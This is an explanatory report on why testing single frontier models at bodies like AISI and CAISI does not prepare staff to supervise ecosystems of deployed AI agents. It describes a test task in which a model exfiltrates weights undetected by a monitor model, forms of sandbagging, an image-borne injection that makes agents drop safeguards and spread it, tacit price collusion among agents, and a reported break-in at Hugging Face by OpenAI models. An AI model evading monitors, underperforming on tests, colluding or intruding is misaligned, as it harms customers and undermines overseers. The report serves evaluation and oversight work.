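# The skills gap between testing frontier AI models and supervising deployed AI agents

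## What do AI evaluation institutes do, and what is an agent ecosystem?

An AI evaluation institute is a public body that mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom established its institute in November 2023, and ten other countries, including the United States, have set up similar bodies. Their staff test one model at a time, mostly before its developer releases it. Companies have begun to use models as AI agents, which take many steps toward a goal with little human direction and interact with other firms' agents. Supervising large numbers of these agents is a different job from testing a model, and the skills gap is the difference between the skills the institutes' staff have and those the supervision would require.

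### The institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name and a narrower remit in 2025. Its director at the time, Adam Beaumont, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that its technical staff had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of that year.

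Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025), the federal measurement and standards agency that houses it, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its work still use CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

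Both institutes rely on companies to share their models voluntarily. AISI has no legal power to compel a developer (the company that trains a model) to share anything, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It had renegotiated these to fit the new administration's priorities by 5 May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

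### How an institute tests a model before release

A model evaluation is a structured test of what one model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, whose contents date from 2025, publicly outlines the method, but AISI withholds some of its methods because the work is sensitive. Testing for cyber risk is a good example of the whole process.

Evaluation institutes decide which harms to study before they test a model. AISI prioritises harms that the most advanced AI makes worse and that would be severe and widespread or threaten national security. Its six priorities in 2025 were cyber misuse, dual-use science (knowledge that can serve good or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems that escape human control, the resilience of society as AI spreads, and AI's influence on people's views and behaviour. For cyber misuse, AISI staff work with specialists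 from the National Cyber Security Centre and other parts of government to identify scenarios in which AI could help an attacker do serious damage, for instance to critical national infrastructure. CAISI has a narrower focus on "demonstrable risks", for which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

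A scenario is too large to test directly, so the team works out what abilities a model would need for the scenario to come true. In the cyber case, these include finding weaknesses in software, gathering intelligence on a target and writing malicious tools. The team also considers how much expertise the user would need. For loss of human control, AISI draws the breakdown as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows link each large ability to the smaller ones it requires and never loop back. One such graph starts from the question of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help, and AISI turned it into 50 test tasks. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior) while completing a legitimate assignment, without a second AI model detecting it.

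Each small ability then needs tasks that a computer can run and mark. By the time of the agenda, AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, with tasks that rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert. Its autonomy tests often use simulated websites and networks, so that a model can act without affecting real ones. Other tests are more like written exams. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test that it developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts compiled 600 questions and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. The roughly 30 frontier models that Scale tested were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about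 67 per cent. The models still answered most of the questions that they recognised as potentially dangerous.

AISI lists limits to this automation. To test whether models comply with criminal requests, its staff wrote questions with government partners, reworded them many times and had a language model classify the answers as substantial, unsubstantial or refused. The test covered only single exchanges in text and measured whether models were willing to help, not whether their help would work.

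Automated tasks also tend to underestimate what a model can do, because a skilled attacker would keep trying where a script would stop. AISI therefore adds what it calls expert probing, in which a team of cyber and AI specialists works with the model in an open-ended way to find the limits of its abilities and records the least human help it needs to finish a task. If an agent fails alone but succeeds after one hint from an expert, an automated test would record a failure and understate the risk from attackers who have their own experts.

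Elicitation is work done during a test to draw out a model's full ability. It matters because a model may fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because the tester set it up badly. AISI's staff rewrite the instructions they give the model, equip it with special tools (for taking apart compiled programs, say), try different ways of organising it into an agent, and sometimes train it further. They have to do this in the limited time that a developer allows before release. Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide abilities. AISI's specialists test the safeguards separately by trying to break them.

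Elicitation is less effective against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. AISI planned tests for three forms of it. A model might recognise the test and underperform, misbehave only when it finds evidence that the date falls after pre-release testing, or misbehave so rarely that a small number of runs would miss it. For example, if a behaviour occurs on average once in a thousand runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a hundred runs.

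Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have few attempts to analyse. If an agent succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 30 per cent, but the conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to about 65 per cent, so the capability could be anything from a curiosity to a serious threat. AISI has been exploring hierarchical Bayesian models as a remedy. These estimate the rates for many tasks and models together, assuming that related tasks have related rates. In the simplest version, if an agent succeeds *s* times in *n* attempts and the average rate on similar tasks is *m*, the estimate is (*s* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*), where *k* is larger when the tasks are more alike. With 3 successes in 10, a group average of 10 per cent and *k* set at 10, the estimate falls from 30 to 20 per cent. The estimate is more precise, but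 if a task really is unlike the others in its group, its estimated rate will be too close to the group average.

The institutes tell developers about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which the developers can then fix. In 2025, according to Beaumont, AISI's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institutes also tell ministers and security officials what the models can now do. In late November 2026, AISI's directors briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks in a letter that AISI published at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*; 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains the occasion). In Washington, CAISI convenes a taskforce of experts from several agencies, who give regular feedback on its evaluations. Companies still decide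 whether to release their models. A committee of MPs listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt unsafe deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Both institutes also test models after release. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. As in pre-release testing, the evaluators work directly with the model and choose the tasks. Post-deployment monitoring instead means collecting and analysing information on how people and firms use AI systems after release, and on the effects of those systems.

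### From one model to many agents

A model on its own takes in text or images and returns an answer. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment account, and lets it take several steps toward a goal with limited human direction. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, for itself or its customers. A developer can deploy its own agents, but many deployers rent a model from a developer and send the model a request over the internet each time the agent chooses its next step.

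An ordinary purchase can involve AI agents from three firms. A customer asks a shopping agent, run by the maker of a shopping app, to find a washing machine for under £400 with delivery by Friday. The agent searches several shops and chooses a £380 machine. The retailer's pricing agent, which resets prices every few minutes in response to demand, registers the extra interest and raises the price to £395. The shopping agent, still within its limit, buys the machine. A payment company's agent checks the order for signs of fraud and releases the money. The app maker and the payment company rent the same underlying model from one developer, while the retailer rents a different model from another.

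Each agent here has done what its deployer wanted, but the three firms are connected in ways that none of them arranged. An exchange between two agents with different owners set the price the customer paid. The shopping agent and the fraud check also use the same model, though the two firms may not know it, so a fault in that model could affect both at once. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many systems fail together because they share a cause.

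Each firm's system also produces telemetry, which is a record of the system's own activity as it runs, such as the tools an agent used, the errors it met and the transactions it completed. The shopping app has a log of the searches and the purchase, the retailer has a history of its price changes, and the payment company has the order and the result of the fraud check. The first developer may have a record of requests from two of its customers, with no sign that they concern the same washing machine. No firm has a complete record of the sale, although every part of it is recorded somewhere.

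An agent ecosystem consists of all the agents in use, the firms that run them, the tools and services they share, and the interactions among them. In the US, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to bring about an "interoperable agent ecosystem", in which agents from different makers can work together. AISI has also considered the risks. In its 2025 agenda, it planned to model several large-scale risks, including instability in markets or communications when many AI agents interact.

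People who write about overseeing such a system often borrow the term market surveillance, which has two meanings. In product law it means checking goods already on sale. An inspector buys a toy from a shop, has a laboratory test it for lead, and orders a recall if it fails. In finance it means watching trading for abuse and disorder. Stock exchange staff look through orders for patterns such as spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing large orders that he intends to cancel. In the washing machine example, a product inspector would take the retailer's pricing agent away and test it, while a financial supervisor would leave all three agents in place and study the searches, prices and payments passing between them. The work AISI and CAISI already do is much closer to product inspection.

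An ecosystem supervisor would be a public body that watches an agent ecosystem as a whole and acts on what it finds. An evaluator has the model in hand, sets the test conditions, and can rerun a test if the result looks odd. A supervisor would study systems held by others in conditions that nobody sets, and would often have to use records to work out what happened in an event that will not repeat itself. The question is how far an evaluator's skills prepare someone for a supervisor's work.

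## Why do tests of single models not show how many agents behave together?

A test of one model estimates how often that model fails under conditions the tester chose. The harm in an ecosystem of agents also depends on how often firms run their agents, whether the agents fail at the same time, and how far one agent's error spreads to others. These factors depend on the ecosystem as well as the model. Agents also behave differently when they deal with other agents, so a failure rate measured in a laboratory may not hold outside it.

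### Rare failures at scale

If an evaluator runs a shopping agent 1,000 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians conventionally use the *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent as an upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* clean runs, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives 0.3 per cent for 1,000 clean runs.

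A small shop that buys 100 items a day could tolerate a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or about one bad purchase every three days. If an app's customers make a million purchases, the same clean test is compatible with up to 3,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the evaluator would need three million clean runs. With only ten clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as about 26 per cent.

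More testing would narrow this gap, and so would a deployer's records of real purchases. However, the limit of 0.3 per cent depends on the test runs resembling real use, so it does not apply to customer requests that the testers never thought of.

### Failures that coincide

A failure rate gives the average number of failures, but the damage often depends on how many happen at once. A payment company's staff can correct ten faulty fraud checks by hand in a day, but they may not be able to correct a hundred.

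Suppose that *N* agents each fail on a given day with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two agents, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is *Np*, whatever the value of *r*. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around its average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. The part inside them grows with *N* because each agent can fail alongside *N* − 1 others, so even a small correlation greatly increases the variance in a large population.

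If 1,000 agents have a daily failure rate of 1 per cent, an average of ten fail each day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and a day with more than 20 failures is very rare. If the correlation between any two agents' failures, *r*, is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. For example, about 109 agents might fail on one day in eleven and none on the other ten. Both populations average ten failures a day, so a supervisor who knew only the failure rate could not tell them apart.

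Evaluators can estimate *p* from a test of a single model. They can also learn something about *r* by giving two models the same tasks and counting how often both fail, but *r* also depends on what the deployed agents share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models, because only well-funded companies can afford to build the best ones. These agents would share weaknesses, and overlapping training data could give even rival companies' models some of the same faults. *How are AI agents used?*, a study from AISI and the University of Oxford (Stein, 2026), identifies updates as a trigger. A faulty update to a popular model affects every agent built on it. An evaluator who finds the fault cannot tell from the model how many firms use it, or whether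 they would all encounter the fault at about the same time.

### Errors that spread

An error can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose that a faulty agent sends its output to *m* other agents, and each of them adopts the error and passes it on with probability *q*. The faulty agent then affects *mq* others on average, those agents affect (*mq*)² more, and so on. The expected total, including the agent that started it, is

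1 + *mq* + (*mq*)² + … = 1/(1 − *mq*)

as long as *mq* is below 1. If *mq* is 0.5, the error reaches 2 agents in total. If *mq* is 0.95, it reaches 20. When *mq* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value and the error can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents.

An evaluator can estimate *q* by sending a model many corrupted messages and counting how often it repeats the corruption. Suppose *q* is 5 per cent. If each agent deals with 10 others, an error reaches 2 agents on average. With 19 contacts it reaches 20, and with 20 contacts it may not stop at all. The model is identical in all three cases, but the number of contacts, *m*, depends on the network. The network also determines how precise the model test must be. At 19 contacts, an evaluator who measures *q* as 4 per cent when it is really 5 per cent will expect an error to reach about 4 agents instead of 20.

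The formula assumes that every contact is new and that all agents have the same number of contacts, which will not hold in real networks. Information can be lost even in a simple chain, where each agent passes its work to just one other. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles, used one language model to write ten factual questions about each, and had another repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles. At the start, the second model could answer about 96 per cent of the questions correctly from the text. After eight rewrites it could answer fewer than 60 per cent. If the losses were even, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which a tester who checked a single rewrite might have accepted. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so the rate is out of date, but a smaller loss would compound in the same way.

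Attackers can exploit the same process. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others, who planted one doctored image in simulated networks of up to a million agents. The image carried instructions that made an agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling of the number of agents added roughly the same number of steps.

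### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

When evaluators call an agent safe, they mean that it responded acceptably to the inputs they gave it. When many agents interact, many of an agent's inputs are other agents' outputs, which the evaluators may never have tested. Even if each agent responds acceptably to every input, their combined behavior can be harmful. For example, if four retailers' pricing agents each learn that cutting prices starts a price war, they may all keep prices high. Customers then pay more, even though each agent obeys its owner and breaks no rule. Hammond and colleagues point out that a system in a network can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally.

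They sort the failures of groups of agents into three classes. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when two delivery agents book the same van. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and leave everyone worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

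- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects, including the correlation and spread described above
- competitive pressure that favours agents with undesirable traits
- feedback loops and other unstable dynamics
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that appear only in the group
- security weaknesses that arise from the connections between agents

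Hammond and colleagues observed that developers were still testing their systems in isolation. Researchers have since run a number of experiments on groups.

### Groups that develop their own biases

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 language-model agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter within about 15 rounds per agent. The oldest model took longer.

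The groups preferred some letters to others even when the individual agents did not. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and given no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By their third round, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to failure depending on which letter they had played first. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but agents that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over many rounds, this difference pushed whole groups toward M.

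The researchers then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled choice. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group with one Llama model to 67 per cent with another. Testing an agent with no history would have shown little difference between these groups.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and his co-authors answered that the models, when asked, described a game against one opponent, not a group. They also argued that a model following a memorised script would not let a small minority overturn a settled choice. These answers make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the bias, but they do not show that the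 result would also hold for prices or contracts instead of letters. The authors list more realistic conventions and social networks as future work.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found that interaction between agents can amplify an individual bias, create a new one or override the model's own preference. The effect did not change in proportion to group size, so an evaluator cannot test ten agents and scale up the result to a thousand.

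### Markets run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked questions, received offers and paid. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches for each request, those built on the better models came close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, getting 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

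All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. An evaluator could find this bias by testing one customer agent against three businesses. Its effect on a market is harder to test because it depends on how businesses react. The researchers expect firms to compete on reply speed instead of price or quality, but the experiment could not confirm this because its simulated businesses did not learn from experience.

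Pricing experiments have examined in more depth how agents react to one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds, without communicating. Each seller was a low-cost model from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. The prompt told the model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Lee measured collusion with an index that is 0 when sellers earn the profit expected under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly would. When all four sellers used the same model, the index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT figure was negative because, in most runs, the sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

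Lee then mixed the models and ran each mix 20 times. If mixed markets were averages of their parts, the two middle columns below would match.

| Sellers | Average of the single-model markets | Index in the mixed market | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 16 |
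| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 |

Gemini always opened with the highest price, and markets with pairs of Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices than the average for the models in them. These gaps are uncertain because results varied widely between runs of the same mix, and none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for seven comparisons. The evidence on stability is firmer. Each market without GPT settled in at least 14 of its 20 runs, while each market with GPT settled in at most 5. A single participant's model could therefore determine whether the market found a stable price.

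The Gemini sellers held prices up, but they also earned less than the sellers using Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. An investigator who suspected the most profitable firm would have picked the wrong one.

How agents behave together depends on deployers' choices as well as on the models. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where economic theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that set a price every round, with a full record of their rivals' prices, could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Prices moved toward cost when the agents instead received summaries of past results and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds. The researchers concluded that auditors need to examine more than an agent's prompt and underlying model. After evaluators have finished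 testing a model, deployers decide what information its agents receive and how often they set prices.

The studies do not yet agree on what protects customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion weakens when the agents differ, although pairing a large model with a small one can strengthen it. It also found that a plain instruction not to collude lowered prices. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. On this evidence, a regulator could not safely require either a variety of models or a standard instruction.

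### What simulation can and cannot settle

All these experiments are tests that evaluation institutes could run. Their staff already test single agents in simulated environments, so going from one agent to fifty is a smaller step than it might seem from the arithmetic above.

Tests of individual agents can even predict some group behaviour if the testers ask how an agent responds to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told an agent how many members of its group held each of two opinions and asked which it supported. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

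*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, *β* is the agent's tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is its own preference. The curve has the same form as a standard physical model of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. The researchers used that model to derive when a group can get stuck on an opinion its members would not have chosen from an even start, which happens when conformity is strong and the agents' own preference is weak. With *β* at 2, for example, a group can get stuck if *h* is smaller than about 0.27. In simulations of 50 agents, the theory separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. About 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the conditions for getting stuck for Google's Gemini, and about 30 per cent did for ChatGPT.

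The researchers call these stuck groups misaligned, by which they mean only that the group ended on the side it would not normally choose, which may do no harm. They also warn that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group permanently, but their main example added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, which is not a small number. Still, the study gives evaluators a practical way to calculate what a group would do from measurements of how one agent reacts to a majority.

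The calculation worked because the researchers had chosen the network. Every agent saw the opinions of all the others, and all of them used the same model. In a real ecosystem, someone would have to find out which agents interact and how often. Researchers can use simulation to show that a failure is possible, identify its cause and estimate where a threshold lies. They can also subject a simulated market to a coordinated attack as often as they like without hurting anyone. But simulation cannot supply the real values of *m* and *r*, or the number of purchases that pass through agents each day.

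Evaluators also cannot simulate every possible ecosystem in advance. A market with four sellers, each run by one of four models, has 35 possible mixes. Lee tested 11 of them, using 176,000 requests to the models. Ten models would allow 715 mixes for the same four sellers, and testing them all in the same way would take more than 11 million requests, even with one prompt, one kind of memory and one set of products. Hammond and colleagues see the main difficulty as making a simulation realistic enough to predict events but simple enough to run and understand. They suggest training smaller models to stand in for larger ones, and checking simulations against real deployments.

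Incentives are especially hard to reproduce. A simulated seller pursues profit because its prompt tells it to. A real retailer may worry about a fine, and it can change supplier or switch off a pricing agent that annoys customers. Its customers can also shop elsewhere. These reactions might stop a failure that looks severe in simulation, or cause one, for instance if many retailers changed to the same supplier at once.

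### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is little direct evidence so far that agents built on language models have caused this kind of harm in ordinary use. Stein, whose data end in February 2026, describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" and says they "have not yet materialised". The incidents later in 2026 in which agents cooperated unprompted add little evidence about markets, because those agents belonged to a single developer and were not trading for different firms.

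Studies of older pricing software provide better evidence because they cover prices that real customers paid. Lee summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Testing either station's software alone would have missed the effect. Other research that Lee cites found price patterns on Amazon consistent with sellers' software colluding without any agreement. These programs were simpler than today's agents, and studies of real markets cannot control conditions as experiments can.

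The lack of reported harm from newer agents is only weak evidence that none has occurred. To detect harm, Assad and colleagues had to compare stations whose rivals used the software with stations whose rivals did not. No firm would hold the full record of a sale like the washing machine purchase, so customers could be paying more without anyone being able to notice.

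## What would the supervisor of an agent ecosystem have to do?

The gaps left by testing suggest that the supervisor of an agent ecosystem would have five tasks: counting the agents and the firms behind them, measuring how far those firms depend on the same suppliers, spotting abnormal activity, reconstructing events that involve several firms, and estimating the effects on prices, users and other firms. To learn whether pricing agents cost customers money, for example, a supervisor would have to find the shops that use them, identify which of those shops share a supplier, and compare their prices with prices elsewhere. No public body does this work for AI agents yet, so the job has no settled description, but people in other professions already do each kind of work on other subjects.

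### Counting the agents and the firms behind them

Statisticians and survey designers count a country's businesses, farms or households and find out what they do. For an agent ecosystem, they would ask how many agents are operating, who runs them and what the agents rely on.

The supervisor would first have to define what counts as one agent. A company whose shopping app runs one program for a million customers could truthfully report one agent or a million. The supervisor would want both figures, because a fault in that one program could affect any of the million customers. They would also record which model and version each agent uses, which outside services it calls, and what it may do without human approval.

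The statisticians would then need a list of firms to sample from. They would include every large deployer, because missing one would distort the total, and choose small firms at random. If they questioned one small firm in 50, each answer would represent 50 firms.

No list of deployers would be complete, but two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many both miss. Suppose a survey finds 300 deployers, a search of public records finds 200, and 60 firms appear on both lists. The search therefore found one in five of the survey's firms. If it also found one in five of all deployers, there are about 1,000 in total, and the two lists together include only 440 of them. This estimate assumes that being on one list makes a firm no more or less likely to be on the other. Firms that advertise their agents may also be more willing to answer surveys, in which case the true number would be higher.

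Researchers currently rely on public information to map the AI supply chain. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched Google for news of partnerships and deals involving 36 developers of large models, month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After they merged variant names and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status.

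That check is good evidence that the recorded links are real, but it cannot show how many are missing. About 80 per cent of the links each came from only one document, while the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models appeared in 35. Private contracts do not appear. The map is therefore most detailed around famous developers, and a furniture shop that privately rents a model would probably be absent.

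Counts of agents have similar gaps. Stein estimated from downloads that tools for taking action, such as sending an email, grew from 27 to 65 per cent of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, but a download does not show whether an agent ever ran the tool. *AgentPulse* (2026) scores 50 agents on 18 signals, and gives an agent with no public code repository or marketplace page zero on the adoption signals. An agent that a bank built for its own use could therefore score zero on adoption while handling millions of payments.

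### Measuring shared dependence

An ecosystem with many deployers can depend on very few suppliers. In a hypothetical example, six firms run 1,000 agents on three rented models, Alder, Beech and Cedar, and take payments through two services, Penny and Florin.

| Deployer | Agents | Model | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app | 400 | Alder | Penny |
| Grocer | 200 | Alder | Penny |
| Furniture shop | 150 | Beech | Penny |
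| Travel agent | 100 | Beech | Florin |
| Pharmacy | 100 | Alder | Florin |
| Ticket seller | 50 | Cedar | Penny |

Competition economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

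The deployers' shares of the agents are 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent, which give an index of 2,450, equivalent to about four equal firms. The models' shares are 70, 25 and 5 per cent:

70² + 25² + 5² = 4,900 + 625 + 25 = 5,550

That is equivalent to fewer than two equal models. The index for payment services is higher still, at 6,800.

The index for models also helps to predict how badly failures will coincide. Written as a fraction, 0.555, it is the chance that two agents picked at random use the same model. Suppose each agent fails on 1 per cent of days, failures of agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.1, and failures of agents on different models are unrelated. The average correlation across all pairs is then about 0.055. By the variance formula for coinciding failures, an average of 10 of the 1,000 agents fail each day, with a standard deviation of about 24, compared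 with 3 if failures were independent. Splitting the agents evenly among the three models would lower the standard deviation to 18.

The same relationship appears in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), a study of farms that take advice from shared models. When all the models are equally accurate, the total loss is

*L* = (*r*/2)[1 + *λ*(*ρ* × HHI + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)]

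Here *r* is the risk of error, *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of farms that use the same model, *n* is the number of farms, and *λ* is the weight given to errors that coincide. Loss rises with the HHI whenever *λ* and *ρ* are above zero. If there are many farms, *ρ* is 0.5 and a second model has a 10 per cent higher risk, moving some farms to it reduces total loss once *λ* exceeds 0.1. Each farm would do better for itself with the most accurate model, so farms acting alone would not choose that mix.

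A supervisor would use the index to decide where to look, because a high index does not prove that harm will follow. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to rank compounds. Only one company can patent each compound, so they have reason to pursue different compounds instead of all choosing the top-ranked one. Shared use also makes it possible to improve a single system, for instance by combining several models inside it.

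The result also depends heavily on whose use the economist measures. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of 1,149 for frontier models on 20 July 2026, equivalent to about nine equal suppliers. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where about 66 per cent of activity went to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. But almost all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Three families would score about 3,333 if their shares were equal, and more if they were not. Both figures may be right for the users they cover, but neither covers all deployers.

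The HHI also doesn't measure indirect dependence, which network scientists study by drawing each firm as a point and each supply relationship as an arrow. Suppose Penny's fraud check runs on Alder. A point's degree counts only its direct links. Alder supplies three deployers and Penny, and Penny supplies four deployers, so each has four customers. But a fault in Alder can also reach the furniture shop and the ticket seller through Penny, although neither rents Alder.

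A contagion measure adds the probability that a failure passes along each arrow. If that probability is one half throughout, the shopping app escapes a fault in Alder only if the fault misses it directly (probability 0.5) and also does not arrive through Penny (0.75). The app therefore stops with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, which puts 250 of its 400 agents out of action on average. The same calculation for every supplier gives these results:

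| Supplier that fails | Direct customers | Firms within reach | Average agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 6 | 475 |
| Penny | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Beech | 2 | 2 | 125 |
| Florin | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 25 |

Without the fraud check, Alder's figure would be 350. An investigator who asked the six deployers which model they rent would miss that difference, because only Penny knows what its fraud check runs on.

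In real networks, different measures also rank different firms first. On the map by Cen and colleagues, Google had the most links, with 1,345. OpenAI scored highest on PageRank, which gives more weight to links with well-connected organisations, and Nvidia had the most organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817. These scores reflect reported relationships, not sales or traffic. A supervisor would also need to know how quickly a customer could switch suppliers. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that when natural disasters struck suppliers, customers' losses were concentrated where the input was hard to replace.

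### Spotting abnormal activity

Fraud analysts at banks and trading-surveillance staff at exchanges look for activity that departs from a normal baseline. They choose something to measure, such as payments per hour, and collect its history. They allow for regular patterns such as busy Saturdays, set a threshold for raising an alarm, and investigate the alarms.

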